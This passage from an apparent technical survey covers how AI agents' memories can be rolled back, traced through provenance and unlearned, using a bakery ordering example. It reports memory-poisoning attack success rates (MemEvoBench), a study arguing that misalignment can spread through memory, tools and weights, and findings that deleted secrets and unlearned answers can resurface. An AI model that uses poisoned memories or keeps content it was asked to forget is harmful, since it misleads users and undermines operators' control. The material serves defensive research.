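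Correcting an agent's memories may also make it safer without erasing them all. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories that mixed correct information with misleading advice. On questions about topics such as health and finance, Qwen3-235B had an attack success rate of 76.9% in the first round. Safety instructions lowered it to 49.1%, and adding a tool for correcting memories lowered it to 20.4%. On tasks that involved using other software, the same measures lowered it only from 77.1% to 69.5%. These memories contained deliberate errors, so they may have been easier to correct than an accurate note that an agent applies too widely.

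Emptying the store also has limits, because it doesn't undo changes the agent has already made elsewhere. The agent may have rewritten its tools, passed its notes to another agent or, if it trains on its own experience, changed its weights. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that auditing or disabling memory is not enough. Where emptying the store does restore an agent's caution, it also deletes the useful lessons.

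## Restoring an earlier version of the memory

An operator who has kept old copies of an agent's memory store can remove a bad lesson by restoring a copy from before the lesson arrived. The agent then keeps everything it had learned up to that point, which it would lose if the operator emptied the store. Programmers do the same with code, using version-control software such as Git. *ChronoMem* describes a system that does this for agents built with Google's Agent Development Kit, an open-source framework.

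### How ChronoMem saves and restores

ChronoMem's database has three main parts. An event log lists every write to the memory in order, with the time of each. After each write, the software also saves a snapshot, which is a copy of the whole memory at that moment. A pointer called HEAD marks the active version, and the agent can read only from that one. If $e_1, e_2, \dots$ are the writes, the snapshot for version $j$ is

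$$S(v_j) = \text{snap}(e_1, \dots, e_j)$$

where $\text{snap}$ means a full copy of the memory that the first $j$ writes have produced.

Suppose an agent orders supplies for a bakery. It writes five notes, and the third is wrong because the agent has misread an email about a public holiday:

| Version | New note |
|---|---|
| 1 | Order flour from the mill before noon |
| 2 | Deliveries go to the back door |
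| 3 | The bakery is closed on Mondays |
| 4 | The mill charges extra for orders under 50 kg |
| 5 | Move Monday's milk delivery to Tuesday |

HEAD now points to version 5. When the bakery runs out of milk on a Monday, the owner tells the software to go back to version 2. It then takes four steps:

1. It loads the snapshot of version 2, which contains the notes about the mill and the back door.
2. It replaces the agent's current memory with that snapshot.
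3. It moves HEAD from version 5 to version 2.
4. It deletes versions 3, 4 and 5.

The database treats these steps as a single transaction, so a crash halfway through can't leave a mixture of two versions.

The restore removes both the mistake and the milk note that the agent based on it, without anyone having to find the milk note. If the owner had deleted only the third note, the milk would still have arrived on Tuesdays. Restoring the whole memory is therefore most useful when nobody knows which other notes a mistake has affected.

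ChronoMem could also rebuild version 2 by repeating the first two writes from the log. Snapshots avoid that work but take up space. If each write adds one note, $n$ snapshots contain $n(n+1)/2$ notes in total, or about two million after 2,000 writes. At 500 characters each, that is about a gigabyte, which is cheap to store.

The restore can still miss some copies of a bad note. Some agents search their memory through a separate index, which ChronoMem updates only after the transaction finishes. If that update fails, the index may still contain the deleted notes until the software tries again. ChronoMem restores only long-term memory, so if the agent has already loaded the note about Mondays into its context window, the owner should also start a new session.

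### Testing an agent after a restore

Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, only 27 included some form of rollback, and none of those reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

*ChronoMem* begins to fill this gap with experiments on two benchmarks: LoCoMo, a set of very long conversations spread over many sessions, and MemoryAgentBench, which gives an agent information a piece at a time. The agent first took in everything, including what came after the point it would later return to. The researchers then asked it in plain language to go back, and ChronoMem restored the version of its memory that seemed to fit the request. The agent then answered questions as if the later information had never arrived.

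For comparison, the researchers tried three methods that did not change the memory. The first only told the model to go back. The second put the entire history into the context window and told the model to ignore the later part. The third retrieved the stored items most similar to the question. The table shows the results on LoCoMo as F1 scores, which measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

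| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 2.3% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Full history with instruction | 19.3% | 20.6% | 13.5% |
| Retrieval alone | 28.9% | 27.1% | 19.4% |
| Restored snapshot | 36.1% | 38.5% | 31.3% |

The advantage was larger on MemoryAgentBench, where Llama-3.1-8B answered 53.8% of questions correctly after a restore and 35.5% with retrieval alone.

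An instruction to ignore later information leaves that information in the model's context. The bakery's agent would still have its notes about Mondays and milk, and it would have to work out which notes came after the chosen point and then answer as though it had never read them. Retrieval selects notes by similarity rather than date, so a question about Monday's deliveries would bring up the later notes first. Restoring the earlier version removes those notes, so the agent can't retrieve them.

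The score of 2.3% probably makes instructions look less effective than they are. Llama-3.1-8B scored 19.3% when it received the full history with the instruction, which suggests that with the instruction alone it often lacked the information it needed to answer. The 19.3% is a fairer measure of how well the model could ignore what it had seen.

All three models were also small, with seven or eight billion weights, and larger ones would probably follow the instruction better. But size alone doesn't solve the problem. Shao and colleagues tested a much larger coding model, and warning it about its memories only partly restored its caution.

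It is hard to tell from these scores how complete the rollback was, because the researchers didn't test an agent that had seen only the earlier part of each conversation. Such an agent might also have scored about 36%, which would mean the restore worked perfectly and the remaining errors came from the model itself. If it had scored 60%, much of the restored agent's shortfall would have come from the rollback. Part of the gain over retrieval may also come from having fewer notes to search.

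### Finding the right version

Most users won't know which version number they want. ChronoMem therefore writes a short description of the change in each version and compares the user's request with these descriptions. It searches them twice, once for matching words and once for similar meanings, and combines the two rankings with the formula

$$\text{score}(v) = \frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{words}}(v)} + \frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{meaning}}(v)}$$

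Here $r_{\text{words}}(v)$ and $r_{\text{meaning}}(v)$ are the positions of version $v$ in the two rankings. A version near the top of both gets the highest score. A separate model then reads the leading candidates more carefully and reorders them.

Suppose the bakery's owner writes, "Go back to before you thought we were closed on Mondays." Version 3's description mentions closing on Mondays, so it would probably rank first for both words and meaning, and score 0.0328. The right answer is version 2, whose description is about the back door. If it ranked fifth for words and fourth for meaning, it would score 0.0310. The model that reorders the candidates would then have to take account of the word "before", because restoring version 3 would bring back the mistake.

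On LoCoMo, ChronoMem chose the correct version only 20.5% of the time. Word search alone scored 9.3%, search by meaning 8.7%, and the two combined 12.0%. For MemoryAgentBench, the paper's results table gives 33.4% but its text gives 39.4%; the table's figure is the more cautious one to use.

Some errors were small. The chosen version was within two steps of the correct one 31.2% of the time on LoCoMo and 58.0% of the time on MemoryAgentBench. Neighbouring versions share most of their notes, so an agent can often answer a question correctly from the wrong version. But a small error matters a great deal if the bad note was added between the two versions.

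The test was harder than real use in one way, because the researchers left dates and version numbers out of the requests. An owner who remembers that the trouble began last Thursday could give the date, and an operator who knows the version number can skip the search. The test may have been easier in another way, because the researchers built each request around information that the right version of the memory already contained, whereas people who want to undo something often describe the mistake that came afterwards.

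Software could show the user the five most likely versions and ask them to confirm the right one. But on LoCoMo, the correct version was among the top five only 38.9% of the time, so the user would also need a way to browse the rest.

### What a restore costs

Restoring an earlier version also removes every good lesson the agent has written since that version. The bakery loses its note about the mill's extra charge, even though that note had nothing to do with Mondays. The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more good lessons the operator loses. If an agent saves ten lessons a week and a bad one goes unnoticed for six weeks, the operator has to give up about 60 lessons to remove it. The operator could copy the good ones out first and put them back afterwards, but would have to work out which of them depended on the mistake.

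The agent also loses its record of what it has done. If a deleted note recorded that the agent had paid the mill's invoice, the agent may pay it again. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent restarted from a saved point may word a request slightly differently the second time, and the outside system will then treat it as new.

When ChronoMem restores a version, it deletes the later ones, so the user can't reverse the restore. The user can try again if the search picks a version that is too recent and still contains the mistake, but if the version is too old, the good lessons saved after it are lost. Other designs could avoid this weakness, which is serious because the search is wrong about four times out of five on LoCoMo.

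The deletion also destroys evidence that the owner could have used to find out why there was no milk. Version 5 would have shown the instruction, and version 3 would have shown the mistake that led to it. *ChronoMem* doesn't specify whether the event log keeps the corresponding writes. If the log does, an investigator could replay them to rebuild the deleted versions, though the paper describes no command for this.

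A safer design would add a sixth version with the same contents as version 2:

$$S(v_6) = S(v_2)$$

The agent would behave the same way, but versions 3 to 5 would remain for inspection, and the owner could return to them. The disadvantage is that a private detail or planted instruction would also remain in the history, so an operator would need a way to blank out old versions. ChronoMem leaves histories with more than one branch to future work.

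### What current products can restore

Commercial tools mostly restore either one memory or one conversation. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* explains how to return a single memory to an earlier text, and Anthropic keeps a similar revision history in its service for businesses. Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* and OpenAI's *Sessions* describe how to undo part of a conversation. OpenAI's *Agent memory* describes agents that store lessons in a folder, which an operator can preserve in a snapshot of the agent's workspace.

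| Tool | What it restores | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| ChronoMem | One user's whole long-term memory in an application | The current conversation and outside systems |
| Google Memory Bank | One memory | Every other memory, including any based on it |
| Anthropic's memory stores | One memory, when the operator writes its old text back | Every other memory, including any based on it |
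| Google session rewind | One session's state and files | State and files shared between sessions, and outside systems |
| OpenAI sessions | One conversation's history | Lessons already saved in files |
| OpenAI workspace snapshots | The agent's files, including its memory folder | Systems outside the workspace |

Google Memory Bank saves a new revision whenever a memory changes. It keeps revisions for 365 days by default, but operators can shorten this period or turn revisions off. They can also label each revision with the document or conversation it came from, which helps if they find out that a source was unreliable. After a memory is deleted, its revisions remain available for only 48 hours. The software can delete a memory automatically if new information seems to contradict it, so if a false lesson displaces a correct one on Friday evening, the correct one may be unrecoverable by Monday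 morning.

Anthropic's *Memory Versions* adds that each version records whether a person, a program or an agent in a particular session made the change. The versions survive if someone deletes the memory, but not if someone deletes the whole store. To return a whole store to last Monday's state, an operator would have to restore each memory separately and delete every one that the agent has created since. A store can hold 2,000 memories, so the operator should use a script. Unlike ChronoMem's restore, this process would leave a record.

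Anthropic's service also has a feature called dreaming, which consolidates a memory store. It writes the result to a new store and leaves the original unchanged, so an operator who doesn't like the result can switch back. Anthropic suggests archiving or deleting the original once the new store is in use. Archiving is permanent, and new sessions can't use an archived store, so it makes sense to wait until the operator is satisfied with the new one.

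ChatGPT keeps a version history of saved memories on some plans. But OpenAI warns that deleting a saved memory doesn't remove the same information from past conversations, which ChatGPT can also draw on if the user allows it.

Google's session rewind undoes requests. If a user has made requests A, B and C and rewinds to before B, the software restores the session as it was after A. It keeps B and C in its log for later investigation but doesn't send them to the model. This avoids ChronoMem's loss of evidence. However, the rewind isn't a single transaction, so Google advises against using it on an active session.

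With OpenAI's session tools, a developer can remove the latest item from a conversation, clear the conversation completely, or start a new branch from an earlier turn. These actions don't change the lessons that an agent has already saved in its memory folder. Removing a mistake from the conversation after a run may not keep it out of future lessons either, because the software copies the exchange to a separate file after each run and draws lessons from that file when the workspace closes.

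The workspace snapshots come closest to ChronoMem. An operator who saved one on Monday can start the agent from it on Friday, and the agent should then have Monday's whole memory folder. Genkit's *Sessions and state* describes a similar feature in another framework, which lets an agent resume from a saved snapshot or branch off from it. Going back to an OpenAI snapshot probably reverts the agent's other files too, so a report it wrote on Thursday would be lost along with Thursday's lessons unless someone had copied it elsewhere.

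## Removing one lesson and everything derived from it

If the bakery's owner could remove only the false note about Mondays, the agent would keep its note about the mill's extra charge. But the agent may already have used the false note to make summaries, plans or skills. These are derived artefacts, and they may contain the same mistake. To find them, the software needs provenance, a record of which entries the agent used to make each one.

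Suppose the bakery's agent has kept such a record for five items:

| Item | Made from |
|---|---|
| Record A: the bakery is closed on Mondays (false) | A misread email |
| Record B: the mill charges extra for orders under 50 kg | An invoice |
| Weekly summary | Records A and B |
| Skill 1: move Monday's deliveries to Tuesday | Weekly summary |
| Skill 2: combine small flour orders until they reach 50 kg | Weekly summary |

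This is a small provenance graph. Arrows lead from both records to the summary, and from the summary to both skills. To remove record A, the software starts there and follows every arrow forward to the summary and the two skills. Record B can stay because no path leads from A to B.

The software clearly has to withdraw Skill 1. The case for withdrawing Skill 2 is less obvious, since combining flour orders has nothing to do with Mondays. But the model had the mistake in its context window when it wrote Skill 2, and it may have added a line that skips Mondays when counting orders. Unless someone can rule this out, the software has to withdraw Skill 2 as well. It can then write a new summary from record B and a new version of Skill 2 from that summary, but it has nothing left from which to rebuild Skill 1.

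### What a deletion leaves behind

Deleting record A alone would leave the summary and both skills in use. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) demonstrates the same weakness in ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. In the Copilot example, the user deleted a fact from the saved memories and asked the model to forget it. Copilot replied that it would not retain the fact, but referred to it later because the chat history still contained it. In the Gemini example, the user deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, but the rest of the conversation still revealed the city.

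A fact can also remain in a model's context after the message that supplied it has dropped out, even when nobody deletes anything. Ohrimenko ran a conversation in which the model received only the five latest messages. By the eighth message, the one in which the user gave their location was no longer included. The model's reply still contained information about the location because an earlier reply that used it was still included.

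Some traces remain in the KV cache, where the software that runs a model stores intermediate results for each token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Each token's results depend on the tokens before it, so if the software deletes a secret from the cache, the results for the text that followed still reflect it. When Yao and colleagues tried this, agents revealed the secret in 13% to 93% of sessions, depending on the type of task. The agents' actions also differed more from those of the never-exposed twin than they did when nothing was deleted.

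The files on disk may keep a copy too. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) gave three secrets to an agent that used Mem0, an open-source memory system, and then deleted every memory about the secrets. None of the remaining memories contained a secret, but all three secrets were still in the files, partly because Mem0's history database keeps the text of deleted memories. The agent wouldn't load that text while working, so the leftover copies matter more for privacy than for behaviour.

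Summaries affect an agent's behaviour, so removing a lesson includes removing it from them. According to *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), deleting only the original record left about as much of the information in the summary as doing nothing. Rewriting the summary from cleaned input, deleting it, or replacing it with a redaction marker each removed all of it, so the choice of method mattered less than reaching every copy.

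Current memory systems seldom remove a lesson and everything derived from it. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), no system passed more than 1.5% of requests to forget something, and most passed none. The best of the memory systems running on GPT-5.6 Luna scored 37.9% for forgetting, but only 20.0% for preserving what it should have kept.

A secret in an agent's answer could be a lucky guess. To rule this out, *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared each agent with a twin that had never seen the secret. The study used 200 user profiles, each with an invented secret code. For each profile, one agent received the code, the software summarised its memory, and the original message was then removed. The twin went through the same steps with a neutral message in place of the code. When asked one direct question, 68% of the exposed agents, which ran on Qwen2.5-7B,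 gave the exact code. On another 200 profiles, with unfamiliar wording and kinds of code, 64% did. None of the twins produced a code in either set.

The summaries in this experiment joined the stored messages together, so most of the codes remained in them. In a harder second experiment, the complete code no longer appeared anywhere in memory, so a search for it would have found nothing. Its three parts survived in separate records, along with the rule for combining them, and three models reconstructed the code in 62% to 99% of cases. When the software also left out one part, no model recovered the whole code, though most still revealed the other two parts.

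Saleh and colleagues then had the software delete or rebuild every summary that its provenance records traced to the deleted message. After that, no agent recovered a code. A filter that stopped agents from saving the code again helped much less, because the old summary still contained it.

Their study also shows that an audit can miss revealed secrets. In one set of tests, the scoring software recorded none for Mistral and Phi-3 because it didn't look where the models put their answers. But the secret appeared in about three quarters of their replies.

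### Replaying the session without the item

Matching the never-exposed twin is harder than keeping a secret, and Yao and colleagues prove how much work it takes.

Suppose a session has $T$ steps and the unwanted item $z$ comes in at step $\tau$. Before then, the agent and its twin receive the same observations, so their states are identical:

$$R_t = R_t^{-z} \quad \text{for } t < \tau$$

The software can reuse this clean prefix as is. From step $\tau$ on, every step starts from a state that may contain traces of $z$. Without a way to tell which parts of that state the model used, nobody can certify that any later summary or plan is free of those traces, so Yao and colleagues treat everything from step $\tau$ onwards as tainted.

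The software goes back to the state after step $\tau - 1$, cuts $z$ out of the next observation, and runs the rest of the session again. This takes

$$T - \tau + 1$$

steps. In a session of 100 steps where $z$ came in at step 80, the software keeps the first 79 steps and replays 21. If $z$ came in at step 5, it keeps only four and replays 96, which is hardly better than starting again.

No exact method can always use fewer runs of the agent. In the worst case, every saved state from step $\tau$ onwards differs from the twin's, so the software can't copy any of them. The last state the two agents share is the one after step $\tau - 1$, and each run moves the agent forward by only one step. The number of runs needed therefore depends on how long ago the item came in, which the provenance graph shows.

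The proof that replay gives exactly the twin's state rests on three assumptions:

- The model's random choices are fixed, so that the same state and observation always lead to the same result.
- Apart from the missing item, the agent receives the same observations as it did the first time.
- After the item came in, the agent made no lasting changes to the outside world.

The first assumption matters because a model that chooses its tokens at random may write different notes on a second run, even where the missing item made no difference. Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, measured this effect in a network of facts and summaries that a Claude model built from 300 medical abstracts, 61 of them from retracted papers. Two builds from the same abstracts differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the retracted papers changed only 6,248. With fresh random choices, replay would still remove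 the false note about Mondays, but some of the bakery's other lessons might come out differently or not at all, so an operator couldn't tell which changes the deletion had caused by comparing the two versions.

The second assumption will often fail when an agent works with people. Suppose the agent proposed a Tuesday delivery and the owner asked whether the bakery was really closed on Mondays. The twin would not have made the proposal, so the owner would not have asked. A replay that includes the question gives the agent a conversation that could not have happened and brings the mistake back into its context. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover cases where a person's messages would have been different.

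The third assumption concerns what the agent has already done, but a replay could also have new effects. During a replay, the software simulates actions with outside consequences instead of carrying them out, so that the agent doesn't order the flour twice.

Yao and colleagues tested replay against simpler methods on three sets of tasks, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each agent a task that might bring out the forgotten item, then asked some of the agents six kinds of question. In the revoked preference test, the agent had to choose between two similar providers, one of which the user had once wanted to avoid.

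| What happens to the agent | Reveals the item during a task | Reveals the item under probing | Avoids the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86–100% | 100% | 100% |
| The software deletes the memory record | 86–100% | – | 100% |
| The user tells it to forget | 0–72% | 100% | 100% |
| The software redacts the source text | 39–94% | 73–97% | 80% |
| The software replays the tainted steps | 0% | 0% | 32% |
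| The software reruns the whole session without the item | 0% | 0% | 32% |

Deleting the record made no difference, because the session's answers, summaries and plans still contained the item. One set of tasks never required the item, so telling the agent to forget it seemed to work perfectly there. Every agent revealed the item when probed, often just by being asked what it had been told to forget.

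The baseline for the last column is the twin, an agent that had never heard of the preference. It still avoided the provider 32% of the time, presumably for ordinary reasons. Redaction left the rate far higher, while replay brought it down to exactly 32%.

Replay also recomputed only 133 tokens on average, compared with 1,235 for a full reset. But a full reset that reused the clean prefix through an ordinary cache recomputed only 202. Replay's remaining saving came from not recomputing later turns unrelated to the item, which were half of the later turns in the experiment. If every later turn had depended on the item, replay would have had no advantage over the ordinary cache.

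The researchers also tried deleting the item and everything derived from it without replaying anything. The agents no longer revealed the item, but they didn't behave like their twins, because a twin would have had its own summary and plan. Someone who removes a bad lesson and everything derived from it therefore has to replace the good parts of what was deleted.

These sessions continued for only twelve turns after the item came in. If the bakery's agent misread the email six months ago, a replay would have to repeat six months of work, including hundreds of messages from an owner who was responding to the agent's mistakes. Replay works well for cleaning up a recent session, but for a memory store with a long history, it makes more sense to repair the affected items one by one.

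### Withdrawing items and repairing them

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, describe a system that does this. If the bakery's owner deleted record A, MemoRepair would take four steps:

1. It withdraws the record, the summary and both skills, so that the agent can't load any of them.
2. It works out which items it could rebuild from what remains. The summary can come from record B and Skill 2 from the new summary, but Skill 1 has no support left.
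3. It decides which of these repairs are worth making.
4. It rebuilds the chosen items in order and tests each one. An item returns to service only if it passes and every repaired item it depends on has passed too.

Withdrawing everything first leaves the agent without useful skills until their replacements are ready. The researchers found that repair took about half as long without this step, but all the affected items stayed in use in the meantime. That might be acceptable for a bakery, but it would be much worse if the bad record were an attacker's instruction to send money.

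The third step weighs the value of each repair against its cost. Let $w_i$ be the value of repairing item $i$ and $c_i$ the cost, and let $x_i$ be 1 if the system makes the repair and 0 if it doesn't. MemoRepair chooses the repairs that give the largest total

$$\sum_i (w_i - \lambda c_i)\,x_i \quad \text{with } x_i \le x_j \text{ whenever } i \text{ needs } j$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight given to costs. The condition on the right means the system can't repair an item without also repairing the items it depends on.

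Suppose $\lambda$ is 1. The summary is worth 2 and takes 3 units of work to rebuild, while Skill 2 is worth 5 and takes 1. Rebuilding the summary alone would lose 1, but Skill 2 depends on it and adds 4, so the system rebuilds both for a net gain of 3. If Skill 2 were worth only 1.5, rebuilding both would lose 0.5, and the system would leave both withdrawn. A standard algorithm finds the best combination exactly, even when there are many items.

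Zhao and colleagues compared MemoRepair with six memory systems, including Mem0 and Zep, on two benchmarks. ToolBench contains records of agents using software tools, and MemoryArena contains long series of tasks that depend on memory. After someone deleted or corrected a record, or a tool changed, the six systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items in use. At least 92% of the agents' later actions relied on invalid information.

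MemoRepair left no affected items in use, but any system that has complete provenance and withdraws everything derived from a bad record would do the same, as would emptying the store. The amount of usable memory the agent recovered afterward is more informative.

After deletions, only 22.4% of the repairable items returned to service on ToolBench, and 5.1% on MemoryArena. These percentages exclude items that MemoRepair had already marked for removal, so the share of all affected items must have been lower. The selection rule accounted for little of the shortfall, since attempting every possible repair would have returned only 24.6% and 5.5%, while using considerably more resources. Many MemoryArena items were like Skill 1 in the bakery and couldn't exist without the deleted record.

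Correcting the wrong information worked better than only deleting it. When the user supplied the right information, 45.1% of repairable items returned on ToolBench and 33.1% on MemoryArena. If the software allows corrections, the bakery's owner should tell the agent that the bakery is open on Mondays and let the system rebuild from there. Someone who wants the agent to forget a private detail doesn't have this option.

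Another way to keep more is to remove only the items that rest entirely on the deleted memories, as the system in *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does. It can safely keep an entry for the mill, because several records mention the mill. Keeping a summary is riskier. The bakery's weekly summary rests partly on a correct record, but it still says that the bakery is closed on Mondays, so someone would have to rewrite it before the agent used it again.

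### Getting complete provenance

MemoRepair and the successful removals in AfterDeleteBench depended on complete provenance, which the experiments supplied. Saleh and colleagues point out that their benchmark was built to record every source, so the result shows the best that provenance can achieve. An agent in ordinary use may have nothing comparable. *MemLeak* (2026) gives the example of a user who shares a photo of a workspace along with a fact about a project. The system may turn these into text entries, embeddings, graph links and further inferred facts, and most systems keep no provenance links between them.

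When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links from MemoRepair's provenance graph, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did. A single missing link can hide everything beyond it. If the bakery's system had lost the link from record A to the summary, it would have deleted the record but left the summary and both skills in place.

The safest rule is to list everything in the model's context window as a source of whatever the model writes. Ameur and colleagues prove that this is enough, provided the original messages are independent of one another. If the model's weights are fixed, a record can influence what the model writes only if the record or something derived from it is in the context.

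A test of the rule used ten long conversations containing 71 secrets, such as door codes, with Qwen2.5-7B writing the memories. The test assumed that, after the user had asked the agent to forget the secrets, a thief took all its files and current encryption keys. With ordinary deletion, the thief recovered something about 70 of the secrets. When the software recorded only the three most likely sources of each memory, the thief could still find out the topic of 13 secrets, but when it recorded every source, the thief learned nothing about any of them.

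Their system, Linera, uses the same links to deal with backups. It encrypts each memory with a key that it computes from the keys of the memory's sources. Once the software has destroyed the key to the original message, it can no longer compute the keys to anything derived from that message. This makes old copies unreadable too, even if nobody knows where they are.

The drawback is that the rule removes a great deal. Suppose a user asks the agent to forget a random share $p$ of the messages. A memory with $f$ messages behind it survives only if none of them is among those, which has a probability of about

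$$(1-p)^f$$

If the user forgets 1% of the messages, a memory written from four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, but one written from a hundred has only a 37% chance. Agents often write new summaries with old ones in view, so the number of messages behind each memory grows quickly. In the experiment, the average memory derived from 181.5 messages, and forgetting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the memories. In an earlier run with a smaller model, forgetting one message erased an average of 58 of the 967 memories across five conversations.

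Mem0 fares even worse. Removing a few messages properly nearly empties its store, because it shows the model the last ten messages whenever it writes a memory. When Ameur and colleagues added complete provenance to Mem0 and removed two of six messages, only 1 of its 11 memories remained. In a longer run, 3 of 130 remained.

Most of the loss is avoidable. When the model wrote its memories from four messages at a time, without seeing older summaries, deleting 1% of the messages erased only 3.8% of the memories. The agent also answered questions better, even before any deletion. Rewriting the lost memories from the surviving messages helped too. With the longer summaries, deletion halved the quality of the answers, and 19 minutes of rewriting restored it fully. An agent that keeps only summaries can't do this, because rewriting requires the original messages.

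One could also ask the model which sources it used. Choudhary had Claude list each item's sources as it created the item, then checked the lists by removing sources and asking the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. For decisions that two names meant the same thing, the lists were right 68% of the time in one test and 85% in another. For summaries, they were wrong about two thirds of the time, almost always because the listed sources were not enough to support the summary.

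The format of the lists explains much of this. A summary makes several claims, and a source that supports one of them may not support the others. When the model listed its sources sentence by sentence, the lists were right 100% and 88% of the time. The software could then delete single sentences, and it kept part of 33 of the 35 affected summaries. The bakery's summary would lose its sentence about Mondays and keep the one about the mill. But the model may repeat a claim from general knowledge when no remaining source supports it, and Choudhary's check would count that claim as sound.

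Without provenance records, the software can only search for text that resembles the unwanted item. Ohrimenko compared this similarity search with DeLLM, a system that records the sources of every reply and gives the model no more than five earlier messages at a time. After users asked DeLLM to delete certain facts, it could answer only 2.5% of questions about them, and it still answered every question about the other facts. On a smaller set of conversations, similarity search could match that level of forgetting only by deleting so much that the model answered just 25.8% of questions about facts it should have kept. A milder setting left 86% of those answers intact, but the model could still answer 9% of the questions about deleted facts.

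An operator can't easily add provenance later. Ding and colleagues point out that a system that merges its notes into short summaries has already destroyed the links a deletion would need to follow. If the bakery's agent has been condensing its notes for a year without recording their sources, the owner may have to choose between restoring an old version and searching by hand.

Even with complete provenance, removing one message and everything derived from it won't remove a fact that also came from another message. If two emails had each said that the bakery was closed on Mondays, removing the first and everything derived from it would leave the second. This meets the twin standard, since a twin that had missed the first email would have learned the same thing from the second, but it may not be what the owner wanted. *MemCut* (2026) tests agents on facts that can have up to ten supporting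 messages. Its simplest method deletes the original disclosure and all its descendants. The others build on this by also searching the conversation for further evidence, and they can fail because the search misses a message or the model keeps one that was found.

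## Experience that has left the memory store

Suppose the bakery's owner removes the false note about Mondays and everything the agent derived from it. The memory store is now clean, but the mistake may have spread beyond it. The company that supplies the agent may have trained its model on the bakery's notes. Another agent, which does the accounts, may have copied the weekly summary. The dairy has already rearranged its delivery round. Changing the store won't fix any of these problems, and each needs a different remedy.

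### Training lessons into the weights

Internalisation means training a model on stored experience so that the lessons pass into its weights. Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, describes a system called POLIS that does this in deliberate imitation of the cultural ratchet. Four small language models, with one to four billion weights each, work as a group:

1. Software writes problems close to the limit of what the group can solve.
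2. Each model answers on its own.
3. All the other models check the answer, and the software discards it unless they unanimously approve.
4. The models rank the approved answers for qualities such as clarity, and the software saves the best in a shared memory.
5. Once 1,024 approved answers have accumulated, every model trains on the shared memory.

The training step changes a model's weights from $W_t$ to

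$$W_{t+1} = W_t + \lambda \nabla_W\, \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\sim M_{t+1}}\big[\log p_W(a \mid q)\big]$$

Here $M_{t+1}$ is the shared memory, and $q$ and $a$ are a problem and its stored answer. The gradient, $\nabla_W$, gives the direction to move the weights to make the stored answers more probable, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the move. (Zhuang prints a minus sign instead of the plus, presumably by mistake, since a minus would make the answers less probable.) After training, the model is more likely to give answers like these even with no notes in its context window.

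On four sets of mathematics and science questions, the models' average scores rose by 8.8 to 18.9 points. Qwen3-1.7B gained the most, going from 37.0 to 55.9. The group accounts for only part of the gain, because for three of the four models, the best method of training a model on its own produced more than half of it. POLIS beat that method by 2.9 to 6.5 points.

Zhuang then removed one part of the system at a time. The original models averaged 41.5, which gives a baseline for each version:

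| Version of POLIS | Average score | Change from the original models |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 54.8 | +13.3 |
| Without the shared memory | 49.6 | +8.1 |
| Without training | 45.5 | +4.0 |
| Without checking by other models | 37.8 | −3.7 |

Without checking, the models in POLIS ended up worse than they started. Xiong and colleagues saw a similar result when their agents stored every attempt, but those agents could have recovered by deleting the bad examples. That would not work in POLIS, where the errors go into the weights.

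The models that never trained gained only 4 points, and emptying the shared memory should erase that gain because their weights stayed the same. In the complete system, deleting the memory would leave the trained weights unchanged. Zhuang accordingly describes the stored answers as temporary scaffolds whose lasting effect comes from training. But Zhuang didn't delete the memory after training and retest the models, so it is unclear how much of the 13.3 points would remain. The 8.1 points gained without the shared memory are a rough guide at best, because those models learned without it from the start.

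POLIS also offers some evidence of compounding, in which earlier lessons make later ones easier to gain. The number of approved answers rose even though the software makes the problems harder as the group improves, but the scores eventually levelled off.

### Taking a lesson back out

POLIS leaves the original weights alone and trains an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that the software adds to them. Leaving out a constant, the result is

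$$W' = W + BA$$

where $W$ is one of the model's tables of weights, and $B$ and $A$ are two much thinner tables. If $W$ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, while an adapter of the kind POLIS uses needs only 128,000.

An operator can reverse the training by removing the adapter, which leaves exactly $W$. If training changed $W$ itself, the operator can load a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before training. Either method discards every good lesson from the training along with the bad one. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds that an adapter may remain recoverable after an operator withdraws it, so if the lesson is private, the operator also has to delete the file. Whichever method the operator uses, they also need to remove the lesson from the memory store, or the next round of training will put it back.

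To remove one lesson exactly, the operator could return to the checkpoint saved before it and train again on everything else. After a single round of training, this produces the model that would have existed without the lesson. It is harder after many rounds, because the models write and check the material for later rounds. If they learned a wrong answer in the third of ten rounds, all the material for the last seven is suspect. Retraining a small adapter may still be affordable, but retraining a large model from scratch usually isn't.

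In machine unlearning, developers adjust a trained model to remove one item and keep the rest, which takes less computation than retraining it from scratch. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step to make the unwanted answer less probable. Most methods also train the model on material it should keep, because both depend on the same weights.

Unlearning methods can do well on direct tests. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment in which a method called ToolDelete removed a fifth of the tools a model had learned to use. The model's score on tasks needing those tools fell from 75.7 to 28.7, while its score with the other tools hardly changed. But a model that has stopped giving an answer may still contain the information, and a small change to its weights can bring the answer back.

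One such change is quantisation, in which a developer rounds the weights so that the model takes up less memory. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, had Llama-3-8B unlearn 400 questions and answers about 20 invented authors. They then rounded the adapter's numbers to 4 bits, which allows at most 16 different values:

| Unlearning method | Unwanted answers before rounding | Unwanted answers after rounding | Other questions answered correctly |
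|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 2.8% | 26.2% | 52.1% |
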